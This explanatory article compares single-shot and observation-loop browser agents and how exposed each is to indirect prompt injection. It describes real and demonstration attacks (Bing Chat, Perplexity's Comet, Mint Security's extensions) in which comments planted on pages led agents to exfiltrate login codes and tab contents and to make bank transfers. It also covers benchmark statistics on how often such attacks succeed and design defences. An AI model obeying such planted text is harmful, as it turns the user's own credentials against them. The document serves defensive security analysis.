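# Single-shot and observation-loop browser agents: speed, reliability and exposure to prompt injection

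## Browser agents, tool calls and indirect prompt injection

A browser agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or finding the cheapest printer with good reviews, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons to achieve it. The agent works out these steps itself, unlike older browser automation, which replayed a script that a programmer had written for one site. Commercial examples include Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

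Browser agents differ in how often the model runs. A single-shot agent outputs all its actions in one inference (one run of the model from prompt to output) and never sees their results. An observation-loop agent runs the model again after each action, with the result added to the prompt, until the model stops. The choice between them affects how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, and what an attacker who has planted text on a web page can make the agent do. The attacker's influence depends less on the number of inferences than on whether the model had already read untrusted page content when it chose its actions. A single-shot agent may or may not have read the page before planning.

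### How a page reaches the model

A language model takes in tokens, which are fragments of text or encoded pieces of an image, so the agent's software first has to convert the page into tokens. Many agents use the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of headings, links, fields and buttons that a browser builds from a site's HTML. Hugging Face's *How to Use Transformers.js in a Chrome Extension* describes an extension in which a small script inside each page extracts this content and passes it to a background process where the model runs. The DOM is complete but long, and much of it concerns layout.

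Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a reduced version of the page for screen readers. It records the role, name and state of each element (a button named "Add to basket", a ticked checkbox) and leaves out most of the rest. An agent that uses the tree has far less text to process, but depends on the site's developers having labelled their controls properly. Other agents take a screenshot, and the model returns a screen position or the number of a marked element. A screenshot captures maps and charts that have no text labels, but the model must be able to accept images.

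The format in which a model receives a page affects where an attacker can hide text. HTML comments, which browsers do not display, reach a model that receives the raw page source but do not appear in the accessibility tree or a screenshot. White text on a white background is invisible to a human visitor but usually remains in the text formats. A product review in plain black type reaches the model in every format.

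### Tool calls and the user's authority

The model only produces output, so other software has to act on it. A tool call is a structured request by the model that this software carries out. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. Hugging Face's example has one tool, getWeather, whose only parameter is a location. If the user asks about the weather in Bern, the model can emit a short marked block containing the tool name getWeather and the value "Bern". A parser finds the block and turns it into an ordinary function call. In a browser, the typical tools are click, fill (which puts a value into a form field) and fetch (which sends a request to a web address). Hugging Face's extension also has tools that list the open tabs and search the browsing history.

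The software that executes a tool call can check that the tool exists and that the parameters have the right type, but the call doesn't record why the model made it. A call to click "Send" is the same whether the user's request called for it or text written by a stranger prompted it.

The effect of such a click depends on whose browser it happens in. When a person logs in to a bank or a mail service, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends with every later request as proof of identity. An agent working inside that browser uses the same cookies, so the bank's server treats the agent's requests as the customer's. Extensions get access to sites through permissions, and Hugging Face's extension asks for access to every ordinary web address so that it can work on any site.

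Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to contain hostile pages by stopping code from one site reading another site's data. A browser agent has legitimate reasons to move data between sites, such as when a user asks it to copy a flight time from an email into a calendar. But the same ability lets text on one site influence what the agent does on another with the user's credentials.

### Indirect prompt injection

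Researchers had known since the first chatbots built on large models that users could type instructions to override the developer's, an attack known as prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone other than the user. When an application retrieves web pages or emails and puts them in the prompt, anyone who can write a web page or an email can plant instructions that the model reads while working for someone else. The paper named this indirect prompt injection.

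Their main real-world target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They placed instructions in HTML comments on a page and then chatted as ordinary users. The planted text steered the model, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Bing's filter let through prompts from the page that it normally blocked when a user typed them. The attacker did not have to script the details. In one session, the planted text asked the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion. The model made small talk about the user's job, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked about pen names and real names.

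In a mock email application, the planted text made the model forward that same text to the user's contacts. Greshake and colleagues distinguished side tasks like this from manipulation of the user's own task, such as making a search summary false or slanted. They demonstrated that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it works.

Indirect prompt injection is possible because of how applications assemble prompts. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page all enter one flat context window, the tokens that the model processes in an inference, and that no mechanism enforces a boundary between them. Developers can label the page text, and model makers can train a model to prioritize some labels over others. This helps, but the labels are also just tokens, and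 training makes the model more likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Databases faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

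Having the model ignore every instruction on a page would not work either, because the user's task may require following some of them. For example, a user may ask an agent to return a pair of shoes by following the steps on the shop's website. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. The wording doesn't prove who wrote it, since any commenter can write "Notice from the site's security team".

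The best-known case in a commercial product concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, two security specialists at Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and pressed the button that summarises the page. A comment under the post contained hidden instructions. Without any further action by the user, Comet's agent obtained the email address on the user's Perplexity account, read a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted both as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

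Chaikin and Sahib describe the same-origin policy as effectively useless in this situation, because the agent holds the user's privileges on every site at once. They notified Perplexity on July 25, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but a retest showed that it was incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, but after publication they found that Perplexity had still not fully mitigated this kind of attack. Their attack was a demonstration, and they report no victims.

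### The threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. The most important one for comparing agent designs has an honest user, an honest site and a hostile third party who can post on that site. The attacker can only write a comment, a review or an advertisement, and has no access to the user's prompt, the site's code, the browser or the model.

Attackers can put text in front of a browser agent with little effort. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* (2026) lists places where agents encounter text written by outsiders, including Amazon reviews, GitHub issues, support tickets and the memo line of a one-cent payment, which appears in the recipient's online bank statement. The attacker does not need to know who will read the text, since it can stay on a popular page until someone's agent visits.

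Browser security assigns trust site by site, which is too coarse for browser agents because a shop's "Buy" button and a stranger's review come from the same site. If the site is assumed to be honest, an agent may rely on what the operator publishes, such as documentation of how the site works, while distrusting what visitors have written there. When an attacker runs the whole site, the agent can't trust the operator's content either, and even a correctly executed purchase can be a fraud.

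### On-device models and Chrome's Prompt API

Most commercial browser agents send page content to a large model in a data centre. Chrome also has a model that runs on the user's computer, which developers can use through the Prompt API. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), developers can send the model text, images or audio and receive text back. They can also attach a JSON Schema, which specifies the structure the answer must have. The API became available to extensions in June 2025 with Chrome 138, and to websites with Google's *Chrome 148* (2026), which was released to the general public on May 5, 2026.

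The interface supplies a model, not an agent. A web page that calls it can't control other tabs, which requires an extension with the right permissions. The interface also lacks built-in tool calls, according to a note in the source code of Flutter, Google's framework for building apps. Developers therefore emulate them by describing the tools in the prompt and parsing the answer, often using a schema to keep the answer well formed. Mint Security built a single-shot agent and an observation-loop agent this way to test how injected text affects each. A schema can guarantee that a tool call has recipient and amount fields, but it doesn't control whether the model fills them with the user's values or an attacker's.

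The context window also limits session length. When a conversation outgrows it, Chrome deletes the oldest exchanges first. Only the system prompt, which contains the developer's opening instructions, is exempt. If an agent keeps adding page content to a single session, the user's original request may be among the first things deleted, unless the developer has put it in the system prompt.

The interface uses Gemini Nano. Many descriptions, including Mint Security's, give the model 1.8 or 3.25 billion parameters (values learned in training), but those figures date from its launch in December 2023. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated on November 12, 2026, gives variants with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters as examples. Chrome measures the speed of the computer's graphics processor and downloads the variant that suits it. In *Google reveals how much free space Chrome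 wants to install local AI*, Kerns (2026) reports that Google confirmed an install size of about 4 gigabytes. The download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space. Both variants are small by current standards, which limits how well they handle long tasks.

Google is testing a successor to Gemini Nano. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in Canary, Chrome's experimental edition, that switches the built-in interfaces to Gemma 4, a newer Google model family with openly available weights. Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* has instructions for developers who want to try it. Google's November documentation still names Gemini Nano.

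By design, Chrome replaces the model automatically and websites cannot detect which version they are using. Thomas Steiner of Google, answering Jax (2025) in *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, wrote that the company sees the model "more as an implementation detail". Another developer in the discussion objected that any model change can break applications built on the old model. Model changes also affect security tests, because a success rate measured through the Prompt API applies only to one variant on one date, and a test repeated months later may measure a different model. Results may also vary between browsers, since Microsoft's Edge offers the same interface with a different model, according to Bogadi (2026) in *Intent to Ship*.

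Running the model locally improves privacy by keeping prompts off Google's servers. It doesn't protect against injected instructions, because a local model also reads trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single context window, and an agent with a fetch tool can still send data to an attacker. Brave reached this conclusion after testing an on-device typing assistant. It also judged that local models may be worse at telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones because they are usually less powerful, but it gave no measurements to support this.

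### Benchmarks

Many of the figures for browser agents' reliability and security come from three standard sets of tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of everyday sites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service, and scores an agent on whether it completes each task. WASP tests security on similar sites. It plants instructions where an ordinary user could post them, then records whether the agent starts to follow them and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. OSWorld covers a whole desktop computer, with 369 tasks that involve office programs, files and web pages.

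## How single-shot and observation-loop agents choose their actions

In pseudocode, a single-shot agent works like this:

```
prompt = instructions + user_request + page_text   # some designs leave out page_text
calls  = model(prompt)                             # the only inference
for call in calls:
    run(call)
```

The model finishes its output before the first call runs, so if a click opens an error page, the next call runs anyway. Some single-shot agents write a short program instead of a flat list, with conditions such as "if the search finds nothing, stop". They are still single-shot because no result goes back to the model.

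An observation-loop agent has the model inside the loop:

```
context = instructions + user_request
repeat:
    context = context + current_page()
    action  = model(context)                       # one inference per turn
    if action == finish: stop
    run(action)
    context = context + action
```

The context grows with each turn. Many agents shorten or drop old pages to save space, but the latest page is in the context whenever the model picks an action. Mint Security says that Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge all use designs close to this one.

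### One task, three agents

Suppose that a user is logged in to a shop, has its home page open and asks the agent to "add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to my cart". The task comes from Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, where they argue that web agents should write a program before they read any page. An observation-loop agent might go through it like this:

| Inference | New in the context | Not yet in the context | Action chosen |
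|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and the home page | Any headphones | Search for "noise cancelling headphones" |
| 2 | Names, prices, ratings and sponsored listings | Full descriptions and reviews | Filter to under $200, best rated first |
| 3 | The filtered list | Full descriptions and reviews | Open the top-rated pair |
| 4 | The seller's description and customer reviews | Whether the shop will accept the order | Click "Add to cart" |
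| 5 | A confirmation message | Nothing the task needs | Finish |

By the fourth inference, the model has read text written by the shop, several sellers, one or two advertisers and some reviewers. All of this text can affect which action the model chooses next.

A single-shot agent that reads the home page has only the request and that page in its context, and must write every call at once. The search box is on the page, so the model can easily write the calls for the search. Mint Security's tools identify a button by a description, so the model can even write a click on "Add to cart" when no such button is in its context. But it can't specify which headphones to add, because its context contains no names or prices. The agent could succeed if the user had opened the filtered list first. This design suits tasks where the page already on screen contains everything the model needs.

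A planner can also work without seeing any page, provided that it has a description of what the site can do. A typed website API supplies one. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, give a search operation as an example. It takes a text query and returns a list of products, each with a stock code, name, price, availability, web address and, where one exists, a rating. The documentation adds that the operation changes nothing on the site and returns an empty list if nothing matches. With a similar operation for the cart, the planner can write:

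```
items = search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
fits  = items that are in stock, have a rating and cost under 200
if fits is empty:
    report "No matching headphones found"
else:
    best = the item in fits with the highest rating
    add_to_cart(best.sku)
```

The planner's context contains the request and the documentation, but never any product, price or review. When the program runs, ordinary code compares the prices and ratings and copies a stock code into the last call, without a model reading the results.

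The planner must define "best" in advance. Here it chose the highest rating, so a pair with a single five-star review would beat one with an average of 4.8 from thousands of buyers. A highly rated carrying case that matched the search could also be selected. An observation-loop agent may avoid these mistakes because the model reads the list before choosing.

The documentation also has to be accurate. In the test shop that Chow and colleagues used, the documentation describes product options as optional, but the cart rejects clothes and shoes unless the call specifies a size and colour. If the headphones came in two colours, the program above might fail in the same way. An agent looking at the product page would see the colour menu.

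### ReAct and what looking adds

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the observation loop its usual form and name. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t on the basis of its context:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Earlier systems had let a language model act and see the result. ReAct added what the paper calls thoughts, passages of reasoning that the model writes between actions. A thought changes nothing on the website, but it stays in the context and affects later choices. In the headphones task, the model might write that the top result costs $220 and that it should look further down.

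One test of ReAct used WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction asked for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. The agent could search, open products, choose options and buy. Using Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters and one worked example in the prompt, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 test tasks. The same loop without thoughts succeeded in 30.1%, and agents trained on human demonstrations in about 29%. Human experts succeeded in 59.6%, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

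This result helped to make the loop popular, but it doesn't measure the value of looking at pages, because the version without thoughts looked at them too. The question-answering tests in the same paper come closer to measuring it, because they compared ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, with a model that reasoned from memory alone. ReAct was better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that required combining several facts (27.4% against 29.4%).

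Yao and colleagues then examined a sample of the wrong answers to the harder questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and none when it used ReAct. But an unhelpful observation could cause ReAct to fail, and 23% of its failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. In other failures, the model repeated the same steps until it ran out of turns.

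The clearest benefit of an observation loop on websites is that the agent can recover from a failed search. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a project called "COVID location tracker" when the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker". The search returns nothing, but an agent in a loop can then try "COVID location". If the user types "furnture" and the agent copies the word into the search box, the model gets a second chance to spot the mistake when it sees the empty result.

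*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) shows a recovery of this kind on a map site. The agent had to find the walking time from a museum to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Its search for "Library at CMU" returned "No results found", so it revised its plan and searched for "Library near CMU".

They also measured the effect of revising plans on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks drawn from WebArena. An agent that kept its original plan solved 43.63% of the tasks, and one that wrote a new plan after every action solved 53.94%. Some of the gain may come from the second planner's extra training on examples of replanning. Both agents looked at the live page while carrying out their plans, so the gap reflects the benefit of revising a plan, and the total benefit of observation could be larger.

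A loop also copes better when a site changes. If the shop moves its cart button, the model finds it in its new place, while a typed operation that presses the old button stops working until someone repairs it. Piet and colleagues accept that the loop is better for sites that change often, open-ended exploration and tasks that span many sites.

A planner that sees no pages can prepare for some of these problems. It can write a program that tries a shorter query when the first one finds nothing, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request before the program runs. But the program handles only the problems the planner anticipated.

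### Two meanings of "single-shot"

Researchers use "single-shot" both for agents that read the page before planning and for agents that don't. Mint Security's single-shot agent first receives the full text of the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) also call their system NOVA single-shot, but its planner writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it receives any information from the screen.

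A planner can also run many times without reading a page. Piet and colleagues propose a compiler that searches a site's API documentation, drafts a program, tests it on made-up responses and revises it. This may take dozens of inferences, all before the program contacts the site. Chow and colleagues built such a system, called Baya.

Crossing the number of inferences with what the planner has read gives four kinds of agent:

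| | Page-blind: chooses actions from the request and trusted documentation | Page-reading: has page content in the prompt when it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| **One planning inference** | NOVA, by Foerster and colleagues | The single-shot extension by Mint Security |
| **Many planning inferences** | Baya, by Chow and colleagues | The ReAct loop, by Yao and colleagues |

Mint Security's agent and NOVA are both single-shot, but only Mint Security's design would pass a hostile comment on the page to the model.

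The table counts only the inferences that choose actions. NOVA runs other models while it carries out its plan, for example to find a button in a screenshot or check whether a cookie banner is visible. These quarantined models return a position or a yes-or-no answer and can't add a tool call to the plan.

A planner that can't see the page may also leave gaps in its plan for page content to fill. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, and leaves the body of the email blank. A hostile calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't change the recipient or add a third call.

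They also point out that fixing the plan early doesn't help if the hostile text is in the user's own request. A user who pastes a paragraph from a website into the prompt exposes the planner to untrusted text, even if the planner never reads web pages itself.

### Borderline cases

Some loops produce several actions per turn. The atomic-agent document *Tools* describes an agent that can operate a browser and produces a list of tool calls at each inference. The software runs the calls, compresses the results and returns them to the model, which then chooses its next move. For the headphones task, such an agent could open three product pages in one turn and compare them in the next. Each list resembles the output of a single-shot agent, since the model can't see the result of one call before it writes the next. But the model receives the results before it writes another list, so the agent as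 a whole is an observation loop and a page-reading planner.

A loop can also hide the results of its actions from its planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a "variable passing" planner, for which the software stores each tool result and shows the planner only a label. If the user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague as a chat message, the planner first calls the email-reading tool and gets back the label #read_emails_0. It then calls the messaging tool with this label as the message, and the software substitutes the real text. The planner runs after every action, as in ReAct, but it is page-blind because it never sees an email.

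Such a planner can solve only what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, for which one series of calls works whatever the data turn out to be. If S(d) is the set of call sequences that solve the task when the data are d, and D is the set of all possible data, the condition is:

⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅

Forwarding three emails meets this condition, because the planner can pass the emails by label. A request to complete whatever is on a to-do list does not, because different lists call for different actions. The headphones task meets it if the shop has an operation that returns the best-rated product below a given price, because the planner can then pass the result's label to the cart. With only a basic search, the planner would have to see the prices.

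Costa and colleagues offer two ways around this limit. The planner can open a stored result and read it, which makes it a page-reading planner from then on. Or it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a dishonest seller might be able to turn a no into a yes but couldn't get a sentence of instructions to the planner. Designs of this second kind fall between a planner that sees nothing and one that reads whole pages, because they let through a small, known amount of untrusted information.

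### Why a fixed high-level plan still leaves clicks open

Plan-and-Act, Erdogan and colleagues' system, uses two models. The planner writes a plan in plain English, and the executor carries it out. For a request to create a shipping report, the first step in the plan is to open the shipping report in the "Reports" section. The executor does this by clicking element 7 of the page and then element 18.

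The planner's prompt does include the HTML of the starting page, and the instructions require the planner to describe that page before it plans. The version that replans also receives the current page after every action.

Removing the HTML from the planner's prompt and turning off replanning would not be enough to keep page content from influencing the actions. For the headphones task, the plan might then consist of three sentences:

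1. Search for noise-cancelling headphones.
2. Choose the highest-rated pair under $200.
3. Add it to the cart.

Nobody who writes on the shop's pages could change these sentences. But the executor still has to turn the third one into a click on a particular element, and to find that element it reads the product page, including the reviews. A reviewer might write that customers must confirm their address in the account settings before they can add anything to the cart. If the executor acts on this, it outputs a click on the account menu. The software carries out the click, because clicking is an allowed action and the menu exists. The agent is now doing something the user never asked for, even though the plan hasn't changed.

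Checking each click against the plan is difficult, because "add it to the cart" doesn't specify which clicks are acceptable. A shop may well require an extra step, such as choosing a colour. Piet and colleagues conclude that injected instructions can still influence an agent with a fixed plan if a model decides from the live page how to carry out the plan.

Newer designs of this type give the executor more freedom to question the plan. The prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tells the executor to assess the current page independently and check whether the planner's instruction still makes sense. If the instruction seems to rest on a false assumption, the executor sends the planner the evidence and a request to reconsider. This can catch a planner's mistakes, but false information on a page can also reach the planner through the executor's message.

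The typed program avoids the problem because its actions have a fixed meaning. As Piet and colleagues note, a click at the same point on the screen may open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. The call add_to_cart(best.sku) does what its documentation describes, whatever the page looks like. No model reads the reviews while the program runs, so an instruction hidden in one has no effect. Fake star ratings could still change which headphones the program adds to the cart.

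## What an injected instruction can do to each design

A single-shot agent that reads the page and an observation loop both have page text in the prompt when the model chooses actions, so a hostile comment can reach either one. The single-shot agent can then run only the calls it has already written, while the loop can explore further and choose new actions based on what it finds. Mint Security built one agent of each kind and tested what a single comment could make them do.

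### Mint Security's two extensions

Both agents are Chrome extensions that use Gemini Nano through the Prompt API. They start automatically on every page the user opens, and the model selects actions based on the page's text. Both agents have fill, click and fetch tools. Fill and click work on any open tab, including background tabs. The model identifies a tab by part of its address or title and a form field by a short description, and the extension looks for the match. A fetch call can include text copied from a tab. The loop also has list_tabs and read for exploring. Neither extension contains anything specific to banking.

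In the first test, the user has a bank's dashboard open in one tab and opens a news article in another. Three of the four comments below the article are ordinary. The fourth is several hundred words long and poses as an automated security directive, posted by an account with a verified badge and a name that suggests a bank's security team. The single-shot agent reads the page and outputs four calls in one batch. The first sends the text of the bank tab to the attacker's server, the next two enter the attacker's account and an amount in the transfer form, and the last presses "Send transfer". The extension runs all four while the user is still looking at the article. The user finds out only on returning to the bank tab, where a message confirms the transfer.

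In the second test, the open tabs include a work email thread, a calendar, an Amazon Web Services portal showing four account IDs, an internal code review and the bank page. A comment under a different article contains an instruction for the agent to send the contents of every other tab to the attacker. In one tool call, the extension collects the address, title and visible text of each tab and posts them to a server that Mint Security set up to act as the attacker's. The extension can do this because it has permission to read every website, which Mint Security says any AI productivity extension requests at installation.

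The article's summary attributes the tab harvest to the agent that didn't make the transfer, but its closing section attributes it to the agent that did. Either design could have harvested the tabs, since doing so took a single call.

The results suggest that a model can resist the comment in one wording and obey it in another. One version of the single-shot attack, which tried to confuse the model about its role, failed in all five attempts. Other versions, written in everyday language, worked in all five. Five attempts are too few to measure a success rate, because an attack that works 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 8% of such tests.

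Mint Security designed both the agents and the attacks, and nobody outside the company uses the extensions. The extensions also act without a user request or a confirmation step, so the comment didn't have to override a task set by the user. The article gives no success rates for the same attacks on both agents, so it can't show which design is easier to hijack. It also doesn't state which version of Gemini Nano was tested.

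### Why one inference is enough

The single-shot agent stole the bank page's text even though its model had read only the news article. The model output a fetch call that referred to the bank tab, and when the call ran, ordinary code copied the tab's contents into the request. The transfer worked similarly, with the model describing the fields and the extension finding them.

Costa and colleagues' planner uses the same kind of substitution to forward emails by label without reading them, which keeps hostile text away from the planner. The substitution helps the attacker in Mint Security's extension, because the model has already read the hostile comment and the attacker has chosen where the data will go.

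An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what is in the victim's tabs. The harvest took whatever was open. The transfer did require the attacker to guess that the victim had a bank page open with a transfer form on it. If the form had been behind a menu, or the bank had asked for a code, the later calls would probably have failed, and the agent had no way to correct them.

### What a loop adds for the attacker

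A loop removes much of the guesswork because injected text can direct the agent to list the tabs, find the bank and read its page before filling in anything. If the transfer form is behind a menu, the agent can see the menu and open it. Mint Security's diagram of its loop shows an attack that begins this way and takes seven inferences.

An observation-loop agent can also use information that doesn't exist when the attack begins. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent had to get a one-time login code from the user's Gmail. A single-shot agent could have requested the code, but it would have had to write all its remaining calls before the email arrived.

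The hostile text also stays in the context unless the software removes it. The model reads it again at every later inference, so it may ignore the text at first and act on it several steps later. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of attacks on web agents, argues that the harm therefore depends on the agent's whole sequence of actions, not on any single output.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this delay occurs, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the banking tasks, the agent acted immediately after reading the injected text in 29% of the runs in which it eventually obeyed. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, it did so in 66% of such runs. The remaining runs needed at least one more inference, which a single-shot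 agent doesn't have. A single-shot agent might still have obeyed the text in those cases, since a model that must write all its calls at once may behave differently.

When an observation loop runs on a vendor's servers, each tab the agent reads goes to the vendor as part of the next prompt. An injected instruction to look through the user's tabs therefore exposes their contents to the vendor, even if nothing reaches the attacker.

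### What each design adds for the defender

The loop's extra inferences also give the model more chances to notice that something is wrong and stop or ask the user. There is some evidence that written reasoning helps. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared loop designs and found that attacks succeeded 50% of the time against ReAct and 64% against another design. The paper attributes the difference to ReAct's written thoughts, which often flagged the injected action as anomalous before the agent carried it out. However, the attacker in this test tampered with the planning stage instead of planting text on a page. Both designs were also loops, so the result doesn't show that a loop is safer than a single inference.

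More reasoning doesn't always make a model better at resisting injected instructions. Jia and colleagues ran several models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B followed the injected text in 32% of runs, down from 42%. But the share rose from 62% to 80% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 6% to 51% for a small Nvidia model based on Llama.

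A defender can inspect the complete list of calls in a batch before any of them runs. In Mint Security's first test, the list contained a request to an unknown server, two entries in a bank form and a click on "Send transfer" while the user was reading the news. Software with a few simple rules, or a person shown the list, could have rejected it before any data or money left. Mint Security's extension ran the calls without any such check.

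In a loop, a check covers one action at a time. Many legitimate tasks require listing the tabs and reading one of them, so the agent may read the bank page before it makes its first suspicious call. If it sends the page's text away before attempting the transfer, blocking the transfer doesn't undo the leak. The developer can still make the agent ask for confirmation before risky actions, or run a monitor alongside it.

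Checking a batch of actions before it runs can also miss harmful ones. The batch may describe a button without showing what the button does, and the page can change before the agent clicks. A batch that carries out the user's task with one wrong value, such as a different account number, may look normal.

### How exposure grows with the number of pages

A loop often reads many pages during one task, and each may contain hostile text. Suppose that every reading of hostile text has a probability p of hijacking the agent, and that the readings are independent. The probability of at least one success in n readings is:

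P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, the risk grows as follows:

| Readings of hostile text | Chance of at least one hijack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

The number n counts only the inferences in which the agent reads hostile text, and most pages contain no attack. If one page in twenty carried hostile text, a task that covered twenty pages would have a risk of about 2%. A single-shot agent that runs on every page the user opens, as Mint Security's does, also accumulates readings over a day, so the loop has higher exposure per task but not necessarily per user.

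Independence is a poor assumption in practice, because a model that reads the same comment in the same situation often responds the same way. Suppose one attack in ten has a 20% chance of working each time an agent reads it, and the other nine never work. The average success rate per reading is still 2%, but an agent that reads one randomly chosen attack twenty times has only about a 10% chance of being hijacked. If one attack in fifty always works and the rest never do, the chance stays at 2% however often the agent reads the text. This kind of correlation always makes the true risk lower than the formula gives.

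Jia and colleagues measured how strong the correlation is. They replayed each AgentDojo run exactly up to the point where the agent first read the injected text, and then ran the rest again, eight times without thinking or four times with it. This let them calculate how much of the variation in outcomes came from differences between situations:

V = Var[p(s)] / (m(1 − m))

In this formula, p(s) is the probability that the agent obeys in situation s, and m is the average of p(s) over all situations. A V of 1 means each situation always ends the same way. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. V depended heavily on the model. It was 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and 0.25 for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. For these two models, a second run was much less predictable from the first.

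The formula also overestimates how often attacks on a larger commercial model succeed when there are many attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on this older Anthropic model worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives about 38% for ten, which is roughly right, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high, probably because nearly all attacks fail in some situations.

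Attempts to attack a very small model were closer to independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports attacks on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Ten varied attempts succeeded at least once in 99.6% of cases, close to the rate predicted for independent attempts. Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded at least once in 93.6% of cases.

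Attackers can also learn from failure, which raises p from one attempt to the next. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injected instructions from real websites and tested them on browser agents. As written, they worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. A program then revised each failed attack based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts, and success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Some of this gain would have come from repetition alone, since 64 independent attempts at 4% would succeed at least once 93% of the time. But an attacker with a copy of the agent can revise the attack in private and post only the version that works. The chance of success on the victim's first reading may then be far higher than the 2% in the example.

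### Where in the task the hostile text appears

The formula also assumes that the agent reaches every hostile text and that all of them are equally persuasive. Rashidi (2026) tested both assumptions in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* by varying where in the task the text appeared.

The study used 20 office tasks, each designed around a sequence of three tools. In one task, the user asks which meetings are scheduled for the week. The injected text appeared in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, which Rashidi calls the injection depth. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a tool such as send_email with the attacker's address or another value the attacker chose. The main test ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once on each task at each depth, with a limit of five turns. Tests with a second model, other wordings and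 other turn limits brought the total to 460 trials.

| Depth of the injected text | Trials in which the agent saw it | Trials in which it obeyed | Success rate over 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline occurred because the agent finished before it reached the injected text. In the meetings task, the agent checked the calendar first and emailed the attacker if the text was there. When the text was in the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts. Another task required finding and then summarising a financial report, so the agent had to open the file, and text planted there worked at depth 2. None of the 20 tasks called for a fourth or fifth tool, so the zeros at those depths are weak evidence about longer tasks.

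When the agent did see the injected text, it also obeyed less often at greater depths: in 12 of 18 cases at depth 1, 4 of 7 at depth 2 and 2 of 7 at depth 3. Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier steps may keep the model focused on its task. With only seven cases at each of the later depths, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the explanation is right, single-shot agents would be at a disadvantage because they read the page with no earlier results in the context, but Rashidi didn't test one.

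Changing the turn limit made almost no difference. At depth 1, the attack worked in 60% of trials with a limit of three or five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven. Allowing a loop more turns doesn't make it more exposed if it doesn't use them to read more text. The wording of the injected instruction seemed to matter more, as in Mint Security's tests. Success at depth 1 ranged from 25% for a neutral request to 75% for text that assigned the model a new role, although the sample was too small to confirm the differences.

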